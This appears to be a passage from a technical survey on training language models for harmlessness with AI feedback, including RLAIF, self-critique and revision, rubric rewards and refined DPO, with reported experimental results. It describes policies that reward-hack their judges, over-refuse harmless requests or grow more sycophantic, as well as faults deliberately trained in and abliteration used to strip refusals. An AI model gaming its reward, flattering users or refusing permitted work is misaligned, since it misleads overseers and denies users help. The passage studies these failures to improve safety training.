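Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and picked the better answer at each turn. The researchers computed Elo scores from 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The policies trained on AI feedback scored as more harmless than both those trained on human labels of harm and the supervised model they started from. Having the judge reason before choosing an answer made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

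The comparison slightly favoured AI feedback. The evaluators had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human labels behind the rival policy came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Some of the lead for AI feedback therefore reflects a better description of the goal, which the researchers could also have given to human labellers. The result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than a person does.

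Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which the policies differed mainly in the source of their labels. The judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, and the policies started from the smallest. Three people rated each answer. On two of the three tasks, it made almost no difference whether the labels came from AI or humans. The policy trained on AI labels beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels.

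Harmless dialogue was the exception, with harmless rates of 88% for AI labels and 76% for human labels. Adjusting for answer length widened the gap slightly, to 91% and 78%. One plausible reason is that the human labels came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which crowdworkers had collected without clear guidelines. An AI judge with a large model's knowledge may have been more consistent. If so, the result is weaker evidence about careful human labelling, such as that behind BeaverTails.

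Both experiments used models that are now outdated. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and current judges are far stronger. But policies have also improved, and a judge has to notice faults in the answers of the policy it is training, so a stronger judge doesn't necessarily provide better supervision.

### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues' alternative, *direct RLAIF*, replaces the reward model with the judge, which scores every answer during reinforcement learning.

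The judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the developer again reads the probability of each rating instead of taking a single number. The reward is the sum of each rating times its probability, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge gives answer C a probability of 0.2 for a rating of 8, 0.5 for 9 and 0.3 for 10. The weighted rating is 9.1, which rescales to a reward of 0.8. If draft A gets 0.6 for a rating of 2 and 0.4 for 3, its weighted rating is 2.4 and its reward is about −0.69.

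On summaries, human raters preferred direct RLAIF to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. On helpful dialogue, they preferred direct RLAIF 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model that training started from. So a model can improve by learning from its own ratings, at least where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

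Lee and colleagues didn't try direct RLAIF on harmlessness. The method is appealing for safety because a developer can revise the judge's instructions without relabelling a dataset and training a new reward model. However, the judge must score every answer that the policy samples in training, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large. A fixed judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, as a reward model does, but the policy trains directly against the judge's errors.

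### Which answers to compare

A developer could create preference pairs without judging any answers by having a much stronger model write the chosen answers and using the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. The chosen answers are good, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this method works badly for safety.

The researchers started with six open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning. They then trained each model with DPO on preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, varying only the source of the answers and labels. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, a reward model picked the best and worst from a pool of answers by 11 models. In a third, the model being trained wrote all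 the answers and the reward model again picked the best and worst. For comparison, they also trained on the dataset's own human-labelled pairs.

The test was 100 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These small models still failed often enough for an easy benchmark to separate the methods:

| Attack success rate | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Best and worst of 11 models | Human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own answers |
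|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

Pairs with GPT-4o's answers were 29 to 49 points worse than self-generated pairs on every model, a gap far larger than sampling error. The choice of data made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the problem.

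Wang and colleagues explain the result as a kind of reward hacking. GPT-4o's answers differ from a small model's in many ways unrelated to safety, and DPO can lower its loss on pairs that mix the two by learning any of these differences. The loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers with nearly no mistakes. The two answers in a self-generated pair share a style, so the policy has to learn from a difference in content.

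It remains unclear what the policies learned instead of safety. The researchers tried to remove the shortcut from a similar dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any change, 49% after matching average length, 53% after matching relevance to the prompt, and 60% after cleaning up the formatting. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that nobody checked whether GPT-4o's answer was safer than the one it was paired with, so the policies probably learned nothing about safety, or the wrong thing, from some pairs.

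The advantage of self-generated pairs over the pool of 11 models is less certain. On three of the six models it is two or three points, which is too small to establish with 100 prompts. Self-generated pairs never did better than the pool on a second measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate by this measure was 68% for self-generated pairs and 12% for the pool. The model trained on self-generated pairs may be declining in its own words or offering safe alternatives, which would be good, or GPT-4o may have missed some harmful answers. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

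Pairs can also be too similar. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, training on pairs with similar representations made a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success rates when the two answers were moderately easy to tell apart. A developer can check for both problems before training by fitting a linear classifier to the pairs, which takes little compute. Near-perfect accuracy suggests a shortcut, and accuracy close to chance suggests that the labels carry little signal.

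Contrasting prompts can also produce preference pairs. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used one model to answer each prompt twice, once with an instruction encouraging the desired behaviour and once with an instruction encouraging its opposite. In the dog example, one instruction might ask for a considerate and lawful reply and the other for a reply that shows no concern for who gets hurt. The answer to the first instruction is automatically labelled as the chosen one, without a judge. In the paper's experiments on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, this method beat RLAIF both when a 7-billion-parameter model generated the data and when a 30-billion-parameter model did.

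The method suits models that are too weak to judge two similar answers reliably, because the instructions make the answers more different. But the label is only a guess about how the model responded. A safety-trained model may ignore the bad instruction and write two good answers, and the label then rejects one of them for no reason. Answers written under opposite instructions may also differ in tone as much as in content, which Wang and colleagues warn about. A judge could check the pairs, and dropping those where it disagrees with the automatic label would address the first problem.

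### Principles that leave the decision to the judge

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't specify how to rate an answer that gives mostly good advice but includes one bad tip. The judge has to decide how much the bad tip matters, and different judges will decide differently.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much a judge's choices depend on the way it applies a list of principles. They had models derive principles from three sets of human preferences and then apply them in two ways. The model either read the whole list and picked an answer, or picked an answer under each principle separately and went with the majority. The two procedures agreed on 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The data concerned general preferences, not harm, so the figure for a safety constitution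 could be higher or lower.

Different models also interpreted the wording differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% agreement within a single model. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if a developer never changed judges, but changing judges adds to it. A developer who upgrades the judge midway through a project has in effect changed the constitution, and should relabel a sample of old pairs to measure the change.

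Revising the principles helps somewhat. Clifford and colleagues dropped principles that rarely applied or often predicted the wrong answer, and rewrote borderline ones after looking at cases where they had failed. Agreement between the two procedures rose from 73% to 78%, though the confidence intervals overlap. For safety, the same approach would mean collecting pairs where the judge and a careful human disagree, and adding a sentence to the principle for each recurring kind of case. For draft A, the sentence might read: "An answer with one seriously harmful suggestion is worse than a refusal, however good the rest is."

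### Length and refusal

The effect of length can be large. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, against 132 for the starting model. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the estimated win rate fell from 71% to 59%, so more than half of the policy's lead over 50% was associated with length. The win rate of the policy trained on human labels fell just as much, which suggests that the bias isn't limited to AI judges. On helpful dialogue, the adjustment lowered the win rate by only two points.

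Labels that reward refusal, like the 0.75 for draft B, are the bigger danger for a safety preference. Better labels alone won't solve this, because the developer wants neither draft. The pair needs to include an answer like C, so it makes sense to sample several answers per prompt and drop prompts for which none is both safe and useful. The helpfulness comparisons in the training mix also help counter refusal. Bai and colleagues also rewrote some principles to tell the judge not to choose overreactive or accusatory answers, and their policies' behaviour seemed to improve, though they give no figures.

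### Errors that more data does not remove

A reward model can still learn the right preference when some labels are wrong at random. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare a good answer with a needless refusal, and the judge mislabels a random 10% of them. The reward model is trained on 900 labels favouring the good answer and 100 favouring the refusal, so it learns to score the good answer higher by log 9, or about 2.2. More pairs make this estimate more precise.

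Now suppose the judge treats any mention of feeding an animal as dangerous. Every pair about feeding a pet gets the wrong label, and training on ten times as many pairs only makes the model learn the mistake more reliably. The overall error rate may still be very low if such prompts are rare. A developer therefore has to check labels by hand within each harm category and each kind of harmless prompt. A second judge from another model family can help find suspect labels, although two judges with similar training may make the same mistakes.

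An AI judge can also fail to return a label. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to classify 200 prompts by topic and intent, and it gave a usable classification for 192 (96%). The other eight were all among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, and the model answered each of them with a refusal or a message of support. A pipeline that silently drops such failures would have a high overall success rate but lose over a third of its data in one of the categories where good labels matter most.

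### Rewards built from a rubric

A single preference label doesn't show why one answer was preferred. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split the judgement into many scores. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. An AI judge scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

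With three invented items, the dog example might look like this:

| | Usable advice | Helps someone do harm | Needless refusal | Reward with harm at −2 | Reward with harm at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Draft B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Answer C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The weight on advice is 1 and the weight on needless refusal is −1. Answer C always wins. The weight on harm determines whether answer A beats answer B, and the developer can now see and change that weight.

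Gaebler and colleagues had a model rank sets of answers with the constitution as a guide, then fitted the starting weights that best predicted those rankings. Only 89 of the items varied enough in the experiments to be worth using. To train a policy, they fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates for each prompt. They did this with three open-weight models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, and each model acted as its own judge.

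For the safety test, the researchers used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF where annotators had found the more helpful answer less safe. Raising the weight on helpfulness made all three policies more helpful but also more harmful, including on categories of harm left out of training. The rubric therefore gives a developer control over the trade-off, but the experiment doesn't show a way to avoid it. A trade-off is most likely on prompts like these, so it might be smaller on a broader set.

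The rubric was better at exposing hidden faults. The constitution prohibits sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Yet when the researchers fitted the rubric's weights to rankings by Gemma, a Google model, sycophancy received a positive weight. An ordinary reward model would have contained the same incentive, but nobody would have noticed. Because the rubric had an item for sycophancy, the researchers could replace the reward with a penalty, and the trained policies became much less likely to rate a poem higher when the user claimed to like it.

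In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased the labels for job recommendations towards gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, and it spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently but no way to express which of them should get which job, so the biased labels had little effect. This is one of the few remedies for a consistent error that work without somebody noticing the error first.

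A rubric can't penalize a fault it has no item for, and a policy optimized against the rubric may move towards those faults. Choosing among fixed candidates puts little optimization pressure on the reward. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their rubric would remain reliable under reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new answers.

### Labels with recorded derivations

OpenAI's rule-based rewards and its safe-completion training for GPT-5 also use written rules in the training signal. Lyu and Rahmani point out that a prompted model still decides whether an answer satisfies those rules. In their own method, the model answers only simpler questions, and fixed rules determine the verdict.

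The model records each prompt's topic, whether the prompt asks for a specific method or for steps, and whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing. It also records whether each answer is a refusal, contains substantive information or points to sources of help. Eight rules use these records to give each answer one of five verdicts, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict is the chosen one. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored records without running the model again. A logic solver confirmed that no two rules can give the same answer conflicting verdicts.

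The dog example shows how such a record helps a developer diagnose a bad label. A question about a barking dog would presumably count as benign. Draft A gives substantive information, so the rules classify it as helpful compliance. Draft B refuses, so it is classified as an unjustified refusal, and draft A wins despite containing the poisoning tip. Answer C ties with draft A, so that pair produces no label. The label preferring A to B is badly wrong, and the developer can see from the record that none of the attributes covers whether the answer itself contains harmful advice. With an ordinary judge, the developer would see only the label.

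Lyu and Rahmani also compared the model's classifications with the majority view of six people. The model disagreed with the majority on whether 43 of 182 prompts asked for explicit steps, and in every case it labelled the prompt as a request for steps when the majority did not. Under the rules, a request for steps on a sensitive topic justifies a refusal, so this error pushes the labels towards over-refusal.

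Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it, a more recent Google model, on 465 pairs labelled this way. The trained model refused 85% of 655 toxic prompts and 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They don't claim that the labels improved either rate. The 41% rate is high, especially since 373 of the 465 pairs favoured a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, but the harmless prompts come from the hard part of a benchmark designed to provoke refusals.

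The researchers also had the same Llama model judge the answers directly, with the rules described in words, and this side result may be the most useful one for practitioners. On the 443 pairs where this judge had a preference, it reversed 93 of the labels, or 21%. The model and the policy were the same in both cases, so the way a developer asks the question can change about a fifth of the labels. The count doesn't show which labels were right, so reading the reversed pairs would be a good use of a limited budget for human checking.

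### Reward hacking as training proceeds

An AI judge that is accurate at the start of training can become unreliable later, even if it doesn't change, because training favours answers that the judge overrates as well as good ones.

Suppose the judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then, on average, half of the difference between an answer's score and the mean score is error. If a policy writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best-scoring one, its score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but its quality only about 1.8. Training on the score can produce worse results than this, because the policy isn't limited to answers it would normally write. A phrase that inflates the judge's score on one prompt may do so on thousands, and the policy can learn to add it everywhere.

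Bai and colleagues saw this happen in policies that trained for too long, which became overly harsh towards users or added the same comforting phrases to most answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Such a sentence might make a single answer kinder, and the reward model had presumably learned this from the labels. But the reward model scores one answer at a time, so it could not penalise the policy for repeating the same phrases across many answers.

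Lee and colleagues found a more trivial case, in which their summarisation policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers used a program to delete these before people rated the summaries. This kept the evaluation fair but left the incentive to produce them in place. That is acceptable for stray punctuation, but it would not be for a safety fault.

The remedy depends on whether the error comes from the reward model or the judge. If the judge would have detected the fault but the reward model was not trained on similar answers, the developer can collect answers from the current policy, have the judge label them and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues point out that AI feedback makes it possible to automate this loop. If the judge itself favors the phrase, new labels will only reinforce the preference, and the developer has to change the principle or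 the judge. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model slows both problems but also limits what the policy can learn.

Stopping training before the policy learns to exploit the judge also helps. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with high rewards, had a separate prompted model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint. For a safety preference, the developer should instead track the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, scored by a judge not used in training. If the reward keeps rising while either rate gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, having models debate before the judge decides can also slow reward hacking.

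## Generating training data by self-critique and revision

An AI judge can only choose among existing answers, so its labels can't supply a better answer that the model never wrote. In self-critique and revision, the model produces that answer by critiquing and rewriting a bad one. The developer then trains the policy on the revised answer alone or on both the original and the revision. Both uses depend on whether the model can detect the fault in its own draft.

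### One round, from draft to stored example

The developer starts with an instruction-following model and a set of prompts likely to provoke harmful answers. Bai and colleagues used an assistant trained only to be helpful, so its first answers were often harmful.

The developer then adds a critique request based on one principle from the constitution. In one such request, the developer asks the model to identify ways in which its last answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. A good critique of draft A would object to the tip that makes the dog ill but not to the advice about talking to the neighbour. The developer then adds a revision request, asking for a new version without the harmful content. If this works, the model replaces the tip with some lawful steps and produces something close to answer C.

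The rewrite has the same format as the draft, so the loop can run again under another principle. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on every prompt and drew one of 16 principles at random each time. Because the number of rounds is fixed, the model has to look for harm even in an answer that is already fine, and an obedient model will invent some. For example, it may object that a log of the barking invades the neighbour's privacy, and then drop that useful suggestion from the next rewrite.

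It is better to let the model conclude that nothing is wrong and leave the answer unrevised. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, listed the kinds of harm and told the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary". In their trials, this wording kept models from needlessly rewriting harmless answers.

Bai and colleagues' model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so they added worked examples to the prompt to prevent this. A filter should remove any remaining outputs with this error, as well as revisions that are still harmful, refuse harmless requests or contain stray text.

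The stored training example contains only the original prompt and the rewrite, not the draft or the critique, so the policy learns to give the better answer straight away. A separate record of the draft, the critique and the principle is still useful, because the developer may later want to build pairs or find out which principle produced a bad batch.

### Training on the rewrite or on the pair

Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrite requires the rewrite to be a good answer, but the draft's quality doesn't matter. A preference pair, with the rewrite as chosen and the draft as rejected, also gives the policy an example of what to avoid. But the label depends only on which answer came second, so the developer assumes that every rewrite is better than its draft.

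Here is what each use would teach if the model revised draft A in four different ways:

| Rewrite of draft A | Training on the rewrite alone | Training on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Answer C | Safe, useful advice | Safe, useful advice, and avoidance of the harmful tip |
| Draft A plus a warning that the tip is cruel | Giving the tip with a warning | That a warning makes the tip acceptable |
| Draft A with an apology and some padding | Giving the tip at greater length | That longer and more apologetic answers are better |
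| Draft B | Refusing a harmless question | That a refusal beats advice with one bad tip |

Weak rewrites do more damage to preference pairs, which label each rewrite as better than its draft, than to a supervised dataset. Suppose a model revises 1,000 drafts, of which 400 are harmful. It detects 80% of the harmful drafts and repairs 75% of those, so 240 rewrites are improvements and 160 remain harmful. Of the 600 harmless drafts, it spoils 60 by refusing or removing useful advice and rewords the other 540. For supervised training, 780 of the 1,000 rewrites are good answers. For training on pairs, the rewrite is clearly better than the draft in only 240 cases, worse in 60, and little different in quality in 700. If every rewrite opens with an apology, the apology is the most consistent difference in the data, and DPO can lower its loss by training the policy to apologise.

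*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) gives a real example of a questionable rewrite. A user asked which bank robbers had got away with it over the years, and the model listed some famous ones. The model's critique was that the list contained no offensive content but the question seemed to glorify crime. Its rewrite began with a lecture on the severity of crime. The original list was arguably the better answer, but a preference pair would have marked it as the rejected response.

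Pairs also cause problems when the model changes too little. If it only deletes the tip from draft A, the two answers are nearly identical, and pairs like that backfired in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used the rewrites for supervised training only. They trained on all four rewrites for each harmful prompt, including those from the early rounds, which gave about 731,000 examples. To preserve helpfulness, they added the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts, two for each. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, so the new model didn't inherit the helpful assistant's weights.

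The researchers scored the drafts and rewrites with reward models trained on human comparisons to see what each round of revision added. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, and the helpfulness score fell. A third reward model, trained on both kinds of comparison, also gave higher scores with each revision. In the samples the researchers read, the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later rewrites was less obvious.

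The researchers recommend treating the scores with caution, because reward models become less reliable at high values. The human comparisons used to train those models also often favored evasive answers, so part of the later rise in scores could come from answers becoming vaguer, although the researchers reported that the rewrites they read were rarely evasive. On this evidence, one or two rounds of revision seem a sensible default, and a developer who wants more should check the effect on helpfulness.

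Crowdworkers found the trained policy more harmless than the helpful assistant, but less harmless than a policy trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than either, but more helpful and more harmless than the model it started from.

Supervised training on the rewrites was mainly meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the policy writes. A policy that almost never produces anything like answer C has little to learn from, and the supervised training makes such answers common from the start. Bai and colleagues used many principles for the same reason. They found that adding principles didn't raise the harmlessness score but did make the rewrites more varied, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of answers to reward.

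"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested whether the critique is necessary by asking the model for a rewrite directly. Writing a critique first made small models' rewrites less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its rewrites were usually less harmful than the drafts. The instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement, so a convincing critique is poor evidence of why the answer changed.

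Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Without critiques, four rounds of revision would take five model calls per prompt instead of nine. A developer with a strong model can test revision with and without critiques on a few hundred prompts before committing to the longer process.

### Scoring the pairs from outside

Refined DPO drops the assumption that every rewrite is better. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, had one model write the draft, the critique and the rewrite, and a separate reward model score both answers. If the rewrite scores *s_r* and the original draft *s_o*, the probability that the rewrite is better is τ = *s_r*/(*s_r* + *s_o*). The loss for the pair is then

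$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=-\tau\log\sigma(m)-(1-\tau)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta_r-\Delta_o)$$

As before, Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. This is RLAIF's loss for soft labels, with DPO's margin *m* replacing the difference between two rewards. With τ = 1, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

Suppose the rewrite scores 0.9 and the draft 0.3, so τ = 0.75. Training then widens the margin between them only to a moderate size, as with a judge's soft label. If both answers score 0.9, τ is 0.5 and the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from a rewrite that is longer but no better. If the rewrite scores lower, training favours the draft.

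Gallego also proposes a simpler rule, in which τ is 1 if the rewrite scores higher than the draft and 0 otherwise. If the judge only answers "safe" or "unsafe", the draft and rewrite can tie, which sets τ to 0 and trains the policy to prefer the draft. The original rule divides zero by zero when both are unsafe. A developer with a yes/no judge should drop ties or set τ to 0.5 for them.

For the safety experiment, Gallego combined AdvBench's harmful instructions with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the company Mistral, wrote the drafts and rewrites, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classified them as safe or unsafe. About 18% of the rewrites failed this check, and ordinary DPO would have treated all of them as chosen answers. Gallego then trained two 7-billion-parameter models in several ways:

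| Share of test answers classified as safe | OpenHermes-2.5 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4% | 3% |
| Supervised training on rewrites | 46% | 40% |
| Supervised training on filtered rewrites | 73% | 63% |
| DPO on draft–rewrite pairs | 94% | 86% |
| Refined DPO | 98% | 96% |

Here, training on the pairs helped far more than training on the rewrites alone. One likely reason is that the prompts were all adversarial, so most drafts were presumably harmful and most pairs were useful for training. Mixtral also wrote both answers in each pair, which avoids the difference in style that arises when a stronger model writes only the chosen one. Filtering improved supervised training by over 20 points but DPO by only 4 and 10 points.

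The 98% and 96% figures are probably too high, because GPT-3.5 graded both the training pairs and the test answers. Its F1 score of 98% on a separate dataset makes this less worrying, but a different judge would have been better.

The check on side effects is weaker. Gallego scored answers to 61 harmless prompts, and refined DPO raised the score from 0.66 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the other. With so few prompts, the standard error is around 0.05 or 0.06, so these gains could easily be chance. The score also measures honesty, so a direct count of refusals would have been a better measure of over-refusal.

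### Constitutional AI on a small open model

Zhang repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. After teaching it to follow instructions, Zhang had it revise its answers to prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and fine-tuned it on 10,000 revised answers. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose between pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers, and Zhang trained the model with DPO on 5,000 of those pairs.

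On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of requests that get harmful answers) fell from 71% to 42%, which is an improvement but still too high for the model to be safe. Zhang compares only the starting and final models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from self-critique and how much from GPT-4o's labels.

The model also became less useful. Its average score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in two-turn conversations out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The first-turn score fell only from 6.84 to 6.63, while the second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, so a test of single answers would have missed most of the decline.

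Some answers ended in a loop, with the model repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang calls this *model collapse*, a term for how models degenerate when trained on model-generated text. The policy seems to have learned to repeat whole sentences because many of the rewrites contained strings of repeated emojis.

Zhang concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves and that the ability emerges with size. But the experiment covers only one model size, and Zhang didn't repeat the training with the emojis removed. The experiment does show that rewrites need to be checked before they are used for training, and a simple program could have found the emojis.

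### When a model can correct its own answer

A model can improve on its own draft, even though the same weights produce the draft, the critique and the rewrite, partly because the critique request asks for something different. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. When the next request asks what was harmful about that answer, the assistant writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The model had this information from the start, but the user hadn't asked for it. The model can also read the complete draft when it writes a critique, whereas it has to write the draft one token at a time.

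Self-critique works less well in mathematics, where a wrong step often reflects something the model can't do reliably, and an instruction to check the working doesn't indicate where the mistake is. That would explain why ChatGPT almost always approved its own working in Madaan and colleagues' mathematics test. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that a vague challenge can even make answers worse. A critique based on a constitutional principle has some outside information to draw on, because the principle specifies what kind of fault to look for.

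Gallego also had the two small models refine their own answers without any training. The share of safe answers rose from 4% to 65% for OpenHermes and from 3% to 90% for Zephyr, so both models were evidently already able to write safe answers.

Chacón Menke and Tan tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 HarmBench prompts, 15 from each of six categories. They first suppressed the models' refusals with *abliteration*, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activity. Any reduction in harm should then come from the critique, not from earlier safety training. Each model wrote one draft, one critique and one rewrite per prompt.

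The two Llama-based models improved the most. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gave no harmful rewrites in several categories. With only 15 prompts per category, though, the true rate of harmful rewrites in those categories could still be about 20%. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less and often failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous. The ordinary Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but then added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

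If the critiques miss the harm, the developer should change the critic or its instructions. If the critiques are right but the rewrites keep the harmful content, the developer should state in the revision request that adding a warning isn't enough. Reading a few dozen critiques alongside their rewrites will usually show which problem a model has.

A model can also recognise harm in one format and miss it in another. After abliteration, Qwen scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. But when Chacón Menke and Tan asked it whether particular actions were wrong, it almost always answered no and scored 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A critique request that lists possible harms might therefore work better than an open question, although the researchers didn't try this.

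Abliteration lowered Qwen's and Gemma's scores on several other tests but hardly affected the Llama models, so damage from the procedure may explain some of the difference between model families. The models were also instructed to refuse harmful requests politely, and the study didn't measure whether the rewrites would remain helpful on harmless prompts.

### Faults that refinement can entrench

If a model's critiques never flag a behaviour, training on its rewrites may reinforce that behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) studied this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by deliberately training faults into models and then applying seven methods, including self-refinement, that train a model to agree with itself.

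The experiments started with seven open-weight models: four versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training), Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Fine-tuning gave each model one of four faults: reward hacking, sycophancy, *emergent misalignment*, or reliance on misleading cues when rating restaurant reviews. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour in general.

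For self-refinement, the faulty model wrote a draft, was told to review it carefully and provide an improved version, and was then trained on the improved version. This procedure did not use a constitution, a separate critique or a filter.

| Fault | Average rate before | Average change in points | Runs in which the fault became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | 20 of 27 |
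| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | 21 of 27 |
| Misleading cues | 40.3% | +0.1 | 14 of 27 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | 6 of 27 |

The average changes cover the models up to 20 billion parameters, but the run counts also include one run for each 70-billion-parameter model. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points for sycophancy. None of the four self-refinement results remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

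The evidence on sycophancy is stronger across all seven methods, where sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs. The runs are not fully independent because they share starting models, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models on their own unrevised answers. This alone reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so much of the benefit in the table may have little to do with revision. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that revision caused the increase in sycophancy. However, the direct comparison between the two methods was not significant.

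The researchers attribute this to some faults being less stable than others. Reward hacking took many forms, and retraining tended to remove them. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of validation and praise, so a model that revised one produced another. This may not hold for larger models. The ten runs with the 70-billion-parameter models covered five methods, and reward hacking rose in all of them, by 23 points on average.

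The starting model also matters. Averaged over five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base Llama-3.1-8B model but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. Self-refinement is probably less risky when applied to a finished assistant than early in training.

The sycophancy test measured whether the model would confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, so it provides no direct evidence about harmful requests. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden prompts, is more relevant to those. After training with these methods, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The paper's main text correctly treats a higher score as more harmful, although one passage in the appendix describes the rise as a safety improvement. However, the initial scores may have been near zero partly because the first round of fine-tuning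 had left the models unable to give useful answers of any kind.

An instruction that names the fault may avoid the problem. Gallego asked Mixtral to make its feedback on users' arguments more objective, then trained another model on the pairs of drafts and rewrites. With refined DPO, the share of answers with the top mark for objectivity rose from 17.1% to 83.1%, while overall quality dropped slightly. Gallego didn't deliberately train a fault into the models, and the experiment used outside scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Still, it makes sense to write a principle against sycophancy even when the project is about harm, and to measure sycophancy before and after training.

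### Replacing poor demonstrations

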